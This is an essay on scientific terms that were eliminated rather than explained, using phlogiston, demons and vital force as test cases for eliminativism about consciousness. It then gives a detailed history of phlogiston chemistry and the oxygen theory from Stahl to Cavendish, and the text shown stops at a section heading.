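# Phlogiston and vital force: scientific concepts that were replaced rather than explained, and whether consciousness could follow them

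## What it means to drop a scientific term instead of explaining it

Scientists once relied on the concepts of phlogiston and vital force but no longer use either. Phlogiston was the supposed principle of inflammability. For most of the eighteenth century, chemists held that a burning body gives it off, and that a metal heated in air also loses it and so turns to calx, a powder now called an oxide. Vital force was a power supposedly unique to living bodies, which physicians and physiologists used to account for whatever physics and chemistry seemed unable to explain about them. Merz (1906) remarked that few ideas had influenced science so strongly and for so long as phlogiston and then vanished so entirely from the textbooks.

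Philosophers have since treated phlogiston and vital force as a precedent. If chemists could discard phlogiston, perhaps a future science of the brain will discard "belief", or even "consciousness". Whether the precedent holds depends on what it means to discard a term, because scientists stop using words for many reasons, most of which imply nothing about whether the word named something real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, an entry by the philosopher William Ramsey, gives the example of consumption. Doctors now call it tuberculosis, but the older doctors who wrote "consumption" in their notes were writing about the same disease.

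### Light and demons

Light is the usual example of something that science explained and kept. Physicists identified it with a form of electromagnetic radiation and corrected much of what people had believed about it, but no one concluded that light doesn't exist. In what philosophers call reduction, scientists keep a term and find out what it refers to.

People once blamed demons for bizarre behaviour that doctors now attribute to schizophrenia, Tourette's syndrome or brain damage. Nothing in the modern accounts is similar enough to a malevolent spirit with supernatural powers to be called a demon, so instead of explaining what demons are, we say they never existed. Dropping a term because nothing in the better theory corresponds to it is called elimination.

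The philosopher Steven Savitt gave the two outcomes their technical names in 1974. A theory's ontology is the set of things that exist if the theory is true. Savitt called a change ontologically conservative if the things in the old theory find a place in the new one, often after some correction, and ontologically radical if they don't. He was writing about the mind, where eliminative materialists expect some or all of our ordinary mental terms to be dropped, as "demon" was. Paul Churchland's *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), the best-known statement of the view, predicts that a better theory will displace everyday psychology rather than smoothly absorb it.

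In *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories*, Rorty (1965) used an imaginary tribe to explain why we deny that demons exist instead of saying that they turned out to be germs. The tribe believes that a different demon causes each illness. Its witch-doctors eat sacred mushrooms and then see the demons beside the patients, a blue one with a long nose next to epileptics and a fat red one next to people with pneumonia. A visitor with modern medicine would tell them that microbes cause pneumonia and that the witch-doctors are hallucinating. But the visitor could not say that demons are nothing but germs, since the witch-doctors were not seeing germs, or that demons are nothing but hallucinations, since hallucinations do not cause pneumonia. The word "demon" had served both to explain illness and to report what the witch-doctors saw, and no single thing in the new account does both. Light,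 by contrast, could be identified with electromagnetic radiation, which comes from the sun, bends in glass and lets us see.

In 1972, the philosopher David Lewis put the general idea in terms of roles. What people ordinarily say about a thing, taken together, describes a role. If something comes close enough to filling that role, the term refers to it; if nothing does, the term refers to nothing. It is hard to say what counts as close enough. Stephen Stich, who had argued for dropping "belief" from scientific psychology, later came to think that nobody could supply a principled measure of how wrong a theory must be before its terms refer to nothing. This is a problem for phlogiston, which philosophers of science still disagree about, though hardly for demons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats full reduction and full elimination as the ends of a continuum, with many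 theory changes falling in between.

Rorty thought the difference between dropping a term and explaining what it names mattered less than it seems to. In his view, "There are no demons" and "sensations are nothing but brain processes" both amount to saying that we could stop using a word to refer to anything and lose no power to describe or predict. Lycan and Pappas (1972), in *What is eliminative materialism?*, pointed out that by this standard we could also drop "table" and talk about clouds of molecules, though with enormous inconvenience, and Rorty did not want to say that there are no tables. They were right to insist that a term either names something, which the new theory then describes, or names nothing. A patient who is told that pain is a process in the brain learns something about pain, which is quite different from hearing the much stranger claim that there is no such thing as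 pain.

### Explanandum and explanans

The tribe used demons to explain illness, and the illness remained after the demons were dropped. Philosophers of science call what needs explaining, here the illness, the explanandum, and what someone offers to explain it, here the demons, the explanans.

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, introduced the terms "explanandum" and "explanans" with the example of a mercury thermometer. When the thermometer is plunged into hot water, its column drops briefly and then rises quickly, and this is the explanandum. The explanans contains statements about the set-up (a glass tube, partly full of mercury, goes into hot water) and some general laws (glass and mercury expand when heated, mercury much more than glass, and glass conducts heat poorly). The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube widens and the mercury sinks. Then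 the mercury warms and expands more than the tube, so the column rises. Hempel and Oppenheim count this as an explanation because anyone who had the explanans beforehand could have predicted that the column would drop and then rise. Strictly, they applied both terms to sentences, not to the things the sentences describe. The looser use, in which burning itself is an explanandum and phlogiston an explanans, is more convenient for history, and the difference doesn't matter here.

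Phlogiston was proposed to explain burning, and vital force to explain the processes of life. Scientists dropped both explanations but kept the phenomena they were meant to explain. Chemists still explain why candles burn, now by the rapid combination of wax vapour with oxygen, and biologists explain how living bodies breathe, digest, grow and heal without appealing to a vital force. Scientists who abandoned these concepts did not conclude that fires are unreal or that nothing is alive.

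Hempel and Oppenheim also required that the explanans, the sentences that give the explanation, be true. They considered requiring only that the evidence strongly support these sentences, but rejected this because we would then have to say that an account was a correct explanation until contrary evidence appeared and then stopped being one. On their definition, phlogiston never explained burning, although chemists had good grounds for thinking that it did. When historians write of what phlogiston theory "explained", they usually mean what it made sense of for the people who held it.

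Sometimes the explanandum, the thing to be explained, is dropped too. Irvine and Sprevak (2018), in *Eliminativism about consciousness*, include spontaneous generation in their examples of things one might strike from the list of what exists. People once believed that living creatures arise directly from dead matter, such as maggots from rotting meat, and so they wanted to know how this happens. In fact the maggots hatch from eggs that flies lay on the meat. There was no spontaneous generation to explain, but maggots did appear on meat, and the eggs explain that. Similarly, in Rorty's tribe, the blue demon's visits no longer needed an explanation, but the witch-doctors' reports of them did. Anyone who wants to eliminate an explanandum therefore still has to explain why it seemed to exist.

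### Questions that lapse

Dropping a term also changes which questions people ask. "What is water made of?" was a good question in the 1770s, when most chemists still counted water as an element, and within about a decade the answer was known to be hydrogen and oxygen. Chemists never found an answer of that sort to "How much phlogiston is in this candle?" and they stopped asking it.

How much acid phlogiston takes up was once a serious question. Richard Kirwan's *Conclusion of the Experiments and Observations concerning the Attractive Powers*, read to the Royal Society in December 1782, reported how much of each mineral acid the alkalis and earths take up at saturation, and how much phlogiston takes up when it converts the acid into a gas. Kirwan treated both quantities as results of measurement. When chemists turned to the oxygen theory, they did not refine the phlogiston figure because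 they had no further use for it.

A chemist today could reply that the candle contains no phlogiston. Unlike saying that a cup of tea contains no sugar, this rejects the question's assumption that the substance exists at all. According to Rorty, the practical effect of elimination is that we stop asking how the dropped entity relates to everything else in the world and ask instead about the relations of other entities. Nobody weighs the phlogiston in a candle, but a student can measure the oxygen it uses up and the carbon dioxide and water it gives off.

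Rorty thought the main reason to deny that demons exist is that doing so removes questions. A witch-doctor could accept every finding of modern medicine and keep the demons, by holding that a disease needs both a germ and a demon, and that the mushrooms really do let people see invisible beings. No prediction would fail. But we would have to ask why only witch-doctors can see demons and why germs cannot cause disease on their own, and neither question arises if there are no demons. Rorty doubted that this refutes the witch-doctor on empirical grounds. Lycan and Pappas accepted his reasoning but thought it did. They argued that simplicity is one of the tests scientists use to choose between empirical theories, so a tribe whose theory fails it is wrong in the ordinary way, as were the believers in caloric, Lavoisier's weightless fluid of heat.

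Scientists may drop a question because they are bored, lack the right instrument or lose funding, so the fact that they dropped it doesn't show that the thing they were asking about isn't real. It was reasonable for chemists to stop asking about the phlogiston in candles because they had learned to explain burning without it. If they had stopped while burning was still unexplained, they would have been neglecting the question.

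### Denying the thing and retiring the word

All the cases of elimination so far involve entity eliminativism, the claim that a certain thing does not exist. Discourse eliminativism is the milder claim that scientists should stop using a certain term or category, whether or not it names anything. Both are often called "eliminativism", and Irvine and Sprevak recommend finding out which one a person means before arguing with them.

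A term can name real things and still have no place in a science, as "weed" has none in botany. A gardener can point to weeds and pull them up, but the word covers plants from many unrelated families, grouped together only because somebody does not want them where they are growing. A poppy may be a weed in a wheat field and a treasured flower in the border next to it. A botanist who sorted plants into weeds and the rest would learn nothing about how they grow or descend from one another.

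Someone can also deny that a thing exists and still want to keep the term for it. The physicist Ernst Mach denied that atoms exist but thought physicists should keep talking about them as an aid to memory and prediction. He was wrong about atoms, but his position was consistent.

The two claims need different arguments. An entity eliminativist needs a description of the thing that believers will accept, or at least some way of picking out what both sides are arguing about, and then a reason to think that nothing of the kind exists. Without that common ground, the two sides are just using a word differently. A discourse eliminativist must show that the word harms research, for example because it is too subjective or produces disputes that nobody can settle. They must also offer something better, since scientists seldom give up a way of working because of its faults alone. The recommendation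 can be limited to science, so historians may keep using "phlogiston" and gardeners may keep using "weed".

In 1997, Paul Griffiths proposed that psychologists stop treating "emotion" as a single scientific category. He argued that the term lumps together automatic, evolved reactions such as fear, more reflective states such as jealousy or shame, and some states that are social constructions. Very different mechanisms probably produce these states, so psychologists should study them under separate headings. One can accept this without denying that people are sometimes afraid. Critics reply that if psychologists had to drop every category whose members differ in this way, they would have to give up "memory" and "inference" as well.

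In *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't* (2021), Ramsey argues that "eliminativism" is the wrong word for proposals to drop a category that has real members but no scientific use. Ramsey calls this category dissolution, to distinguish it from the claim that a category is empty. Tümkaya's *Method Before Ontology* (2026) disagrees on historical grounds. Tümkaya argues that early writers on eliminative materialism, including Rorty, were mainly giving advice about how to revise, replace or retire mental terms as science advances, and that they saw the line between reduction and elimination but denied that it mattered much. Tümkaya may be right about what they intended, but "botanists have no use for weeds" and "there are no weeds" are still different claims, and evidence for the first does not support the second.

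Some philosophers deny that phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience, exists, while others only want scientists to stop using the word "consciousness". Many of their opponents argue that felt experience is something to be explained, like burning, rather than something proposed as an explanation, like phlogiston, so phlogiston's fate doesn't show that felt experience will be dropped too.

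## What phlogiston theory explained, 1697 to 1783

In the late 1660s the German chemist Johann Joachim Becher argued that natural bodies consist of water and three earths, which he called vitrifiable (able to melt into glass), mercurial and inflammable. Georg Ernst Stahl, who taught medicine and chemistry at Halle, adopted this list and renamed the inflammable earth phlogiston, a name that appears in his *Zymotechnia fundamentalis* of 1697. Hahn's *Georg Ernst Stahl* (2026) traces the theory to smelting. Stahl believed that a society damaged by the Thirty Years' War needed a strong economy, and that this required craftsmen who understood the chemistry of their trades.

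Chemists used the word "principle" for a basic constituent that gave a body some characteristic property. They held that a thing burned because it contained the principle of inflammability. Stahl admitted that nobody could obtain this principle by itself. In 1718 he explained that, because he could not observe any properties it had on its own, he had named it after its effect, calling it phlogiston from the Greek for burning.

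Stahl thought of phlogiston as the material of fire and distinguished it from heat, which he took to be a motion of particles. It was plentiful in fats, coal, bitumen and sulphur, and almost absent from water, common salt and sand. He wrote that once burning had scattered it into the air, no human art could collect it again.

### Burning, calcination and smelting

Charcoal was Stahl's main example of a body that is nearly all phlogiston. On his account, burning charcoal releases its phlogiston into the surrounding air, with heat and light, and leaves a little ash.

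Stahl knew that nothing burns without air and that a fire in a closed vessel soon goes out. He thought that air can take up only so much phlogiston, as water can dissolve only so much salt. When the air is saturated, the phlogiston has nowhere to go and the burning stops. For the same reason, no metal turns completely to calx in a small closed vessel. Stahl thought that plants removed phlogiston from the atmosphere. He regarded the air as only a receptacle that did not combine with anything.

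Calcination, the turning of a metal to calx, was the same process, since Stahl regarded a metal as a compound of its calx and phlogiston:

metal − phlogiston = calx

Smelters did the reverse when they heated a calx with charcoal and got metal. Phlogiston passed from the charcoal, which had plenty, into the calx, which had none:

calx + phlogiston = metal

In modern terms, the metal takes up oxygen when it turns to calx, and the charcoal later removes that oxygen. Whewell, a Victorian historian of science, observed that most of Stahl's explanations become modern ones if the transfer is inverted, so that a substance gains oxygen where Stahl had it losing phlogiston. The inversion also changes which substance is simpler. Stahl thought a calx was an ingredient of its metal, whereas modern chemists consider the metal an ingredient of its oxide.

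Some facts fitted the theory badly from the start. Blumenthal and Ladyman (2017), in *The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791*, point out that metals calcine without giving off light, although phlogiston was supposed to escape from them just as from a fire. Chemists also knew that the calx of mercury returns to metal when heated alone, with no charcoal to supply the missing phlogiston. Neither difficulty weakened the theory much while there was no better account of burning.

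### Stahl's two demonstrations

Stahl's evidence came from the laboratory and the workshop. When tin melts, an ash forms on its surface. When Stahl stirred in a little oil, pitch, resin, tallow or other animal fat, the ash became tin again. These materials have little in common except that they all burn, so he concluded that each had given the ash the same thing.

Stahl's more celebrated demonstration concerned sulphur. He fused one part of powdered sulphur with two or three parts of an alkali to make a red substance called liver of sulphur. After about fifteen minutes over the fire, this became a white, bitter salt, then called vitriolated tartar and now potassium sulphate, which showed no trace of sulphur. Yet when he heated the salt with charcoal, the liver of sulphur came back within another fifteen minutes, and he wrote that one could repeat the change a hundred times. Since the salt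 contained vitriolic acid (our sulphuric acid), he inferred that sulphur is vitriolic acid plus phlogiston. According to Whewell, Stahl rather regretted publishing the experiment and said that the arrogance of certain contemporaries had provoked him into it.

Johann Juncker, whose textbook presents Stahl's chemistry more clearly than Stahl did, spelled out the reasoning. Vitriolic acid doesn't burn, alone or joined to an alkali. When mixed with charcoal, it yields sulphur, which burns more readily than the charcoal did. Juncker concluded that the inflammable matter must have come from the charcoal. He thought it was a real material, not merely a way of talking about what burns, because chemists could add it to bodies or remove it at will.

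Blumenthal and Ladyman call this a rational interpretation for its time, and I think that is fair: 

it linked two operations that look quite unlike each other, and the changes were reversible. The weak point was the assumption that inflammability must reside in a particular substance. The experiments showed that something had passed between the bodies, but not what it was or which way it went. Stahl was right to class the recovery of tin with the making of sulphur, since in both cases the charcoal or fat removes oxygen.

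Other chemists obtained similar results. *The 'Instrumental' Reality of Phlogiston* (Kim 2008) describes how Étienne-François Geoffroy, a member of the Paris Academy of Sciences, used a large burning lens in 1709 to turn iron, copper, tin and lead into glassy substances, then recovered the metals by melting these on charcoal. He attributed the recovery to an oily "sulphur principle", which he later identified with Stahl's phlogiston. He could also turn gold and silver to glass, but could not recover them.

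Nobody isolated phlogiston, and Macquer's *Elements of the Theory and Practice of Chymistry*, the most influential chemistry textbook of the century, explained why. A chemist could remove phlogiston from a body either by offering it another body to join, which moved it from one compound to another, or by burning it off, which let it escape. Macquer also taught that anything inflammable contains phlogiston, but that a body which does not burn may contain it too, as some metals do. This made phlogiston hard to test for, because a failure to burn never counted against its presence.

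### Colour, smell and the making of acids

Phlogiston replaced older principles of fire and sulphur, so chemists used it to explain much besides burning. They held that it made metals malleable and ductile, and that it gave bodies their colour, smell and flavour. Late in life, however, Stahl decided that colour came from the way bodies reflect and refract light. Juncker continued to treat phlogiston as the matter of colour and held that a body's shade depended on how much of it the body contained.

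Phlogiston theory also covered acids. Stahl observed that sulphur can give off a volatile, weaker acid, and thought that this was vitriolic acid with some phlogiston added. In 1766 the English chemist Henry Cavendish adopted the idea, holding that the volatile acid contains less phlogiston than sulphur does. Vitriolic acid therefore had the least phlogiston, the volatile acid had more, and sulphur had the most. A modern chemist would keep this order but explain it as a decreasing share of oxygen.

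Some of the compositions Stahl proposed were inconsistent with each other. He held that nitric acid, like sulphur, was vitriolic acid joined to phlogiston, although sulphur is a yellow solid with none of nitric acid's properties. He also thought that phosphorus was phlogiston joined to marine acid (now called hydrochloric acid), and in one place he treated marine and nitric acid as the same. Blumenthal and Ladyman conclude that the experiments did not settle many of these compositions, and that some had no experimental support.

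### Why calx weighs more than metal

A calx weighs more than the metal it forms from, by about a tenth in the case of lead, although one would expect it to weigh less if the metal had lost phlogiston. Stahl knew this and gave several explanations, one of which was that a calx is heavier because it is denser than its metal. But Robert Boyle had already found calxes to be less dense, and packing the same matter more tightly does not add to its weight.

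*Lavoisier—The Crucial Year* (Guerlac, 1961) showed that for much of these seventy-five years chemists disputed whether metals gain weight when calcined, so they were not ignoring a plain refutation. Boyle had reported in 1673 that copper, tin, lead, steel and zinc all gain weight, but other experimenters found that antimony lost weight. The Dutch physician and chemist Herman Boerhaave weighed an iron bar hot and cold, found no difference, and concluded that fire has no weight. He suspected that calxes picked up acid from the fuel, or particles from the vessels and the iron ladles. In 1753 Rudolph Augustin Vogel of Göttingen reported that only lead grows heavier, that tin and copper stay the same, and that zinc and antimony become lighter.

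Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau, a Dijon lawyer who had taught himself chemistry, settled the question of whether metals gain weight when calcined in a book of 1772. He tried to explain why each of the conflicting reports had gone wrong. The antimony that lost weight, for example, was a crude sample that was a quarter sulphur. In his own experiments he avoided burning lenses, which make metal spatter and fume, and preheated his earthenware to drive off moisture. He stirred the metal so that air reached all of it, and kept heating until the change was complete. Copper, iron, steel, tin, antimony, bismuth and zinc all gained weight, each by a characteristic amount. He also heated half an ounce of copper shavings for five hours in a covered porcelain vessel, over a fire hot enough to seal the lid. Hardly any of the copper calcined, and it seemed to have lost about half a grain.

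Macquer praised the experiments before the Paris Academy in February 1772, with the young Antoine Lavoisier in attendance, but doubted Guyton's theory. Guyton wanted to keep both Stahl's phlogiston and Newton's gravity. In 1764 Chardenon, a physician and Guyton's predecessor in the Dijon academy, had proposed that phlogiston is naturally light and lifts the bodies that contain it. A critic replied that every astronomer and physicist who believed in universal gravitation should oppose him.

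In *Dissertation sur le phlogistique*, Guyton de Morveau argued from buoyancy instead. Each pan of a balance holds two lead cubes of 573 grains each, one on top of the other, with 6 grains of cork between the cubes in one pan. In air, the pan with the cork sinks. Under water it rises, and it takes 28 grains to restore the balance, so adding the cork has made the load lighter. If phlogiston stands to air as cork stands to water, a metal should weigh less in air than its calx. With these proportions the difference is 28 parts in 573, or about 5 per cent.

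The cork works because it displaces a lot of water, but a lump of metal displaces very little air. A hundred grams of lead take up about nine cubic centimetres, and that much air weighs roughly a hundredth of a gram. Buoyancy cannot reduce the lead's apparent weight by more than this, whatever light ingredient the lead contains, yet the calx is about ten grams heavier.

Guyton's phlogiston nonetheless had ordinary, positive weight. Chang's *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* notes that only a small number of chemists entertained the idea of negative weight, though popular accounts often attribute it to phlogiston's defenders. Once Lavoisier had shown that metals absorb air when calcined, a more common answer was that they lose phlogiston at the same time. By 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley was attributing the extra weight of red lead, a calx of lead, to the air and water that he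 drove out of it by heating. This explained how a metal could gain weight while losing phlogiston, but the substance chemists could now collect and weigh was not phlogiston.

### Was phlogiston the theory of the whole field?

Historians long described phlogiston as the central idea of eighteenth-century chemistry. The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn did so in 1962, and Hahn still calls Stahl's account the first overarching chemical theory and says it was dominant for fifty years. Kim disagrees, arguing that French chemists mainly studied salts and that phlogiston was one fairly ordinary substance among the many they handled.

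Kim's main evidence is the affinity table that Geoffroy presented in 1718. At the head of each of its sixteen columns he put a substance, and below it he listed the substances that combine with it, from strongest to weakest, so that anything higher in the column would displace anything lower. A fixed alkali, for instance, would displace a metal from an acid. Geoffroy included the oily principle, or phlogiston, in the table and used it to solve Stahl's puzzle of how to separate vitriolic acid, the strongest acid, from salt of tartar, the strongest alkali. No other acid or alkali could do it. Geoffroy's answer was phlogiston, which binds the acid more tightly than the alkali does and forms sulphur with it. Kim concludes that phlogiston was as real to these chemists as any other substance, because they knew it by what it did in their operations, even though they could not isolate it.

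The operations associated with phlogiston did not keep its meaning fixed. Boerhaave had defined fire, which he considered weightless, by the expansion that a thermometer measures. Teachers in Paris then tried to combine this fire with the phlogiston that chemists moved from body to body. Macquer distinguished free fire, which heats bodies and makes them fluid, from phlogiston, a fixed fire that does neither. Kim argues that by the 1760s phlogiston in France had become mostly a textbook topic with a list of inconsistent meanings.

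Macquer's book supports part of her case. He rejected Stahl's four principles in favour of earth, air, water and fire, and he thought heat was a substance, whereas Stahl had thought it was motion. But he kept phlogiston and used it to explain metals, sulphur and charcoal. A chemist could study how acids combine with alkalis without thinking much about phlogiston, but could not study burning or smelting that way. Kim's argument is therefore an objection to the idea that a single theory governed all of chemistry, but a much weaker objection to the idea that phlogiston was the standard explanation of fire and metals.

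In *The Reality of Phlogiston in Great Britain*, Stewart (2012) finds a new concept of phlogiston among British chemists rather than a decaying one. These chemists were collecting gases, and in 1766 Cavendish suggested that the inflammable air (hydrogen) that acids release from metals was the metals' phlogiston. In the early 1780s Richard Kirwan, whose figures for the phlogiston in acids came from this line of work, said outright that inflammable air was phlogiston. His phlogiston was a gas that he could collect and weigh. Stahl had called phlogiston the material of fire, but Kirwan held that fire, heat and light repel it.

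Stewart writes that by 1783 Kirwan, Cavendish and Lavoisier all agreed on how to make inflammable air and how to recognise it, by its lightness and explosiveness. They disagreed about what it was. Kirwan thought it was phlogiston itself, Cavendish thought it was a compound of phlogiston and water, and Lavoisier thought it was a compound of hydrogen and caloric, with no phlogiston.

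## How oxygen chemistry replaced phlogiston, 1772 to about 1800

Lavoisier began to form his own account of calcination in 1772, the year he heard Macquer praise Guyton's weighings. Robert Boyle had thought that metals gain weight because particles of fire pass through the glass and lodge in them. If so, a metal heated in a closed vessel should grow heavier while the air loses nothing. In 1774 Lavoisier calcined metals in closed vessels and found that the weight they gained roughly equalled the weight of the air they had taken up. Blumenthal and Ladyman (2018) argue in *Theory comparison and choice in chemistry, 1766–1791* that this removed the main evidence for phlogiston. Stahl had inferred phlogiston from the fact that something passes between charcoal and a calx, and Lavoisier now had a candidate for what passes that he could weigh.

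At Easter 1775, Lavoisier told the Paris Academy in his *Memoir on the Nature of the Principle Which Combines with Metals* that metals combine with the healthiest and purest part of the air. Priestley had announced this gas in 1774. He called it dephlogisticated air because he thought it contained no phlogiston and could therefore take up more from a burning body than ordinary air, which already contained some. The Swedish chemist Carl Wilhelm Scheele had discovered the gas independently.

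### The mercury experiment

Lavoisier set out the evidence most clearly in his 1789 textbook, *Elements of Chemistry*. He describes putting four ounces of mercury into a glass flask whose long, bent neck opened under a bell-glass in a trough of mercury. The flask and bell-glass enclosed about 50 cubic inches of air. He kept the mercury close to boiling for twelve days. On the second day red specks appeared on its surface. They grew and multiplied for four or five days, then stopped.

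When the vessels had cooled, 42 to 43 cubic inches of air remained, which put out a taper and suffocated animals within seconds. The red specks were calx of mercury and weighed 45 grains (a grain is about a twentieth of a gram). Lavoisier then heated this calx by itself in a small retort until the glass was almost red hot. The calx turned back into 41½ grains of liquid mercury and gave off seven or eight cubic inches of a gas in which a taper burned with a dazzling light.

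Lavoisier's measurements of volume and weight roughly agree. The enclosed air had lost seven or eight cubic inches, and the calx gave back the same volume of gas. In becoming mercury again, the calx went from 45 grains to 41½, a loss of 3½. He put the weight of the gas at half a grain per cubic inch, so seven or eight cubic inches would weigh 3½ or 4 grains. When he mixed the gas with the spent air, the mixture behaved like ordinary air.

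Lavoisier admitted that it was hard to save all the air and all the calx in a single run, and that he had combined the results of two or three runs into one account. His figures may be tidier than those from any one run, but they are good. Oxygen makes up 7.4 per cent of calx of mercury, so 45 grains should yield about 41.7 grains of metal.

Burning iron gave a larger effect. When Lavoisier burned 100 grains of iron in the purer gas, it gained 35 grains, and 70 cubic inches of the gas disappeared. At half a grain per cubic inch, the missing gas also weighed 35 grains.

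These sums show that a metal takes up part of the air and that this accounts for the whole gain in weight. They don't rule out something nearly weightless leaving the metal, so chemists could still hold that phlogiston escaped as the gas went in. Mercury was harder for them to explain because its calx turns back into metal without charcoal. Priestley admitted in 1783 that the arguments from mercury had strongly inclined him to give up phlogiston.

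### Lead from inflammable air

Priestley kept believing in phlogiston because of an experiment on lead. *Experiments Relating to Phlogiston, and the Seeming Conversion of Water into Air* explains how he came to accept Kirwan's view that inflammable air is phlogiston. If that view was right, and a calx is a metal without its phlogiston, then a calx heated in inflammable air should absorb the gas and become metal. Priestley drove all the air out of some minium, a red calx of lead, and set it on a piece of broken crucible. He put this inside a large glass receiver that stood over water and was full of inflammable air, then focused sunlight on the minium with a burning lens. The minium turned black and then became molten lead, while the water rose in the receiver as the gas disappeared.

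In his most careful run, Priestley heated minium (an oxide of lead) in inflammable air (hydrogen), and 101 ounce measures of the gas shrank to two (an ounce measure is the volume of an ounce of water). The lead he obtained was indistinguishable from any other. He got no metal when he heated minium in ordinary air, dephlogisticated air (oxygen) or fixed air (carbon dioxide), but he did in alkaline air (ammonia), from which he had already made inflammable air with electric sparks. He also recovered tin, bismuth and silver in inflammable air, and copper and iron less completely. Stahl had said that nobody could obtain phlogiston by itself, but Priestley now seemed to have done so.

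The philosopher Alan Musgrave counts this as a successful prediction of the phlogiston theory. Anyone who shared Kirwan's view would have expected it, but Priestley wrote that he had "no fixed opinion on the subject" beforehand. He had thought it more likely that only part of the gas would go into the calx and some other kind of air would be left. He was persuaded when almost all of the gas disappeared.

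If lead is calx plus inflammable air, it should weigh more than the calx it came from, but this further prediction was harder to test. Priestley often tried to weigh the difference, but some of the calx always evaporated in the heat. He had no doubt that the gas would turn out to add enough weight.

### Water in the receiver

*Experiments on Air*, published in 1784, describes the work Cavendish began in the summer of 1781 to find out what becomes of the air that disappears when something burns in it. He fired inflammable air and common air together with an electric spark in a closed glass globe, and dew formed on the inside of the glass. When he mixed 423 measures of inflammable air with 1,000 of common air, nearly all the inflammable air and about a fifth of the common air disappeared. To collect enough dew to examine, he burned a steady stream of the two gases and led the product through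 a glass cylinder eight feet long. He got 135 grains of water, which had no taste or smell and left no sediment.

A friend of Cavendish's described these results to Lavoisier in the summer of 1783. According to Cavendish, Lavoisier could hardly believe them until he had repeated the experiment. Lavoisier thought that oxygen made acids acidic, so he expected burning inflammable air to produce an acid. Chang reports that Lavoisier had looked for one in 1777 and again in 1781 and 1782, and had missed the water each time.

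Once he accepted the result, Lavoisier concluded that water is a compound of oxygen and inflammable air, which he renamed hydrogen, Greek for "water-former". This answered Cavendish's suggestion of 1766, because the inflammable air that acids release from metals could now come from the water. It also gave Lavoisier a new reading of Priestley's experiment, in which the gas never entered the lead at all:

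calx (lead + oxygen) + hydrogen = lead + water

Priestley had not seen water forming because his receiver stood over water. If Lavoisier was right, the calx should lose weight as it became metal, and water should appear in a dry apparatus.

In *Experiments and Observations Relating to Air and Water* (1785), Priestley reported melting iron in dephlogisticated air (oxygen) until it would take up no more, then heating the resulting calx in inflammable air (hydrogen). He expected the iron to gain weight, but a piece of 11½ grains lost 2½. He repeated the experiment over mercury, with everything as dry as he could make it, and saw drops gather and run down the glass. In one trial the calx lost 1.5 grains and the water weighed 1.7. Water is eight-ninths oxygen by weight, so 1.5 grains of oxygen should make 1.69 grains of water, close to what he measured.

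Priestley conceded that he had been too hasty in calling inflammable air pure phlogiston. He still thought that the experiment required phlogiston, because the iron must have lost it on melting and recovered it from the inflammable air. For a while he also accepted Lavoisier's conclusion, drawn from passing steam through a red-hot iron tube, that the water broke up and released inflammable air. Further trials and the arguments of the engineer James Watt convinced him again that the gas came mainly from the iron.

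Priestley later turned against the new account of water. In February 1788, in *Experiments and Observations Relating to the Principle of Acidity*, he wrote that chemists now generally admitted that water consists of inflammable air (hydrogen) and dephlogisticated air (oxygen), and that he had once agreed. The following year, in *Objections to the Experiments and Observations relating to the Principle of Acidity*, he objected that with proper care he always got some acid from firing the gases together, so water could not be the only product. Cavendish had also found this acid, and had attributed it to traces of phlogisticated air (nitrogen) in the mixture. When he added more nitrogen, the liquid needed about three times as much alkali to neutralise it, and when he used enough inflammable air, he found no acid. This explains Priestley's acid well, and Cavendish had published it five years before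 Priestley objected.

### Cavendish's bookkeeping

Cavendish accepted all the facts about water and kept phlogiston. He suggested that inflammable air is most probably water united to phlogiston, and that dephlogisticated air is water deprived of its phlogiston. He put this in words, but it is easier to check in symbols. Let φ be phlogiston, and let W₁ and W₂ be two quantities of water, which need not be equal:

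inflammable air = W₁ + φ

dephlogisticated air = W₂ − φ

In the phlogiston account, when inflammable air and dephlogisticated air burn together, the excess phlogiston in the first makes up for what the second lacks, leaving only the water that each contained. The weights also match if phlogiston weighs almost nothing and dephlogisticated air supplies about eight times as much of the water as inflammable air does.

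The table below shows the main reactions in both systems, with M for a metal, H for hydrogen and O for oxygen. The letters stand for ingredients and are not modern formulas.

| Reaction | Lavoisier | Cavendish |
|---|---|---|
| Firing the two gases | H + O = HO | (W₁ + φ) + (W₂ − φ) = W₁ + W₂ |
| Calcining a metal | M + O = MO | M + (W₂ − φ) = (M − φ) + W₂ |
| Heating a calx in inflammable air | MO + H = M + HO | (M − φ + W₂) + (W₁ + φ) = M + W₁ + W₂ |
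| Passing steam over hot iron | M + HO = MO + H | M + W₁ + W₂ = (M − φ + W₂) + (W₁ + φ) |

Every line balances because any balanced equation in Lavoisier's column still balances when each H is replaced with W₁ + φ and each O with W₂ − φ. Cavendish recognized this, writing that adding dephlogisticated air to a body comes to the same thing as taking away its phlogiston and adding water. He thought that perhaps no body is entirely free of water, so it would be very difficult to decide between the two theories by experiment.

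Cavendish gave one reason for preferring phlogiston, and admitted that many people would find it weak. Burning reduces plants to water, fixed air and phlogisticated air. On Lavoisier's theory, plants are those three substances with oxygen removed, which makes a plant simpler than its own combustion products. Cavendish thought it more natural for the great variety of plants to come from something more compounded.

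Cavendish's account kept phlogiston but gave up much of what Stahl had meant by it. Stahl thought phlogiston escaped into the air during calcination, whereas Cavendish thought calx of mercury contained as much phlogiston as the mercury had. He thought other metals did lose some phlogiston when calcined.

Historians disagree about how sound the theory was. Chang finds no contradictions in it. Blumenthal and Ladyman point out that in 1785 Cavendish treated removing dephlogisticated air from a body as equivalent to adding phlogiston to it, although his own equation also requires subtracting some water. They also find his account of calxes inconsistent with his account of acids. This second complaint is more serious, because the first error can easily be fixed by keeping track of the water.

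It is unclear whether Cavendish thought water was a compound. In *Air and Water*, Jungnickel and McCormmach (2016) compare two readings of his paper. On one, water is made of inflammable and dephlogisticated air, as Lavoisier held. On the other, water is a simple substance, inflammable air is water with too much phlogiston, and dephlogisticated air is water with too little. His wording supports both readings, and Jungnickel and McCormmach doubt that anyone can now settle the matter.

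### "A veritable Proteus"

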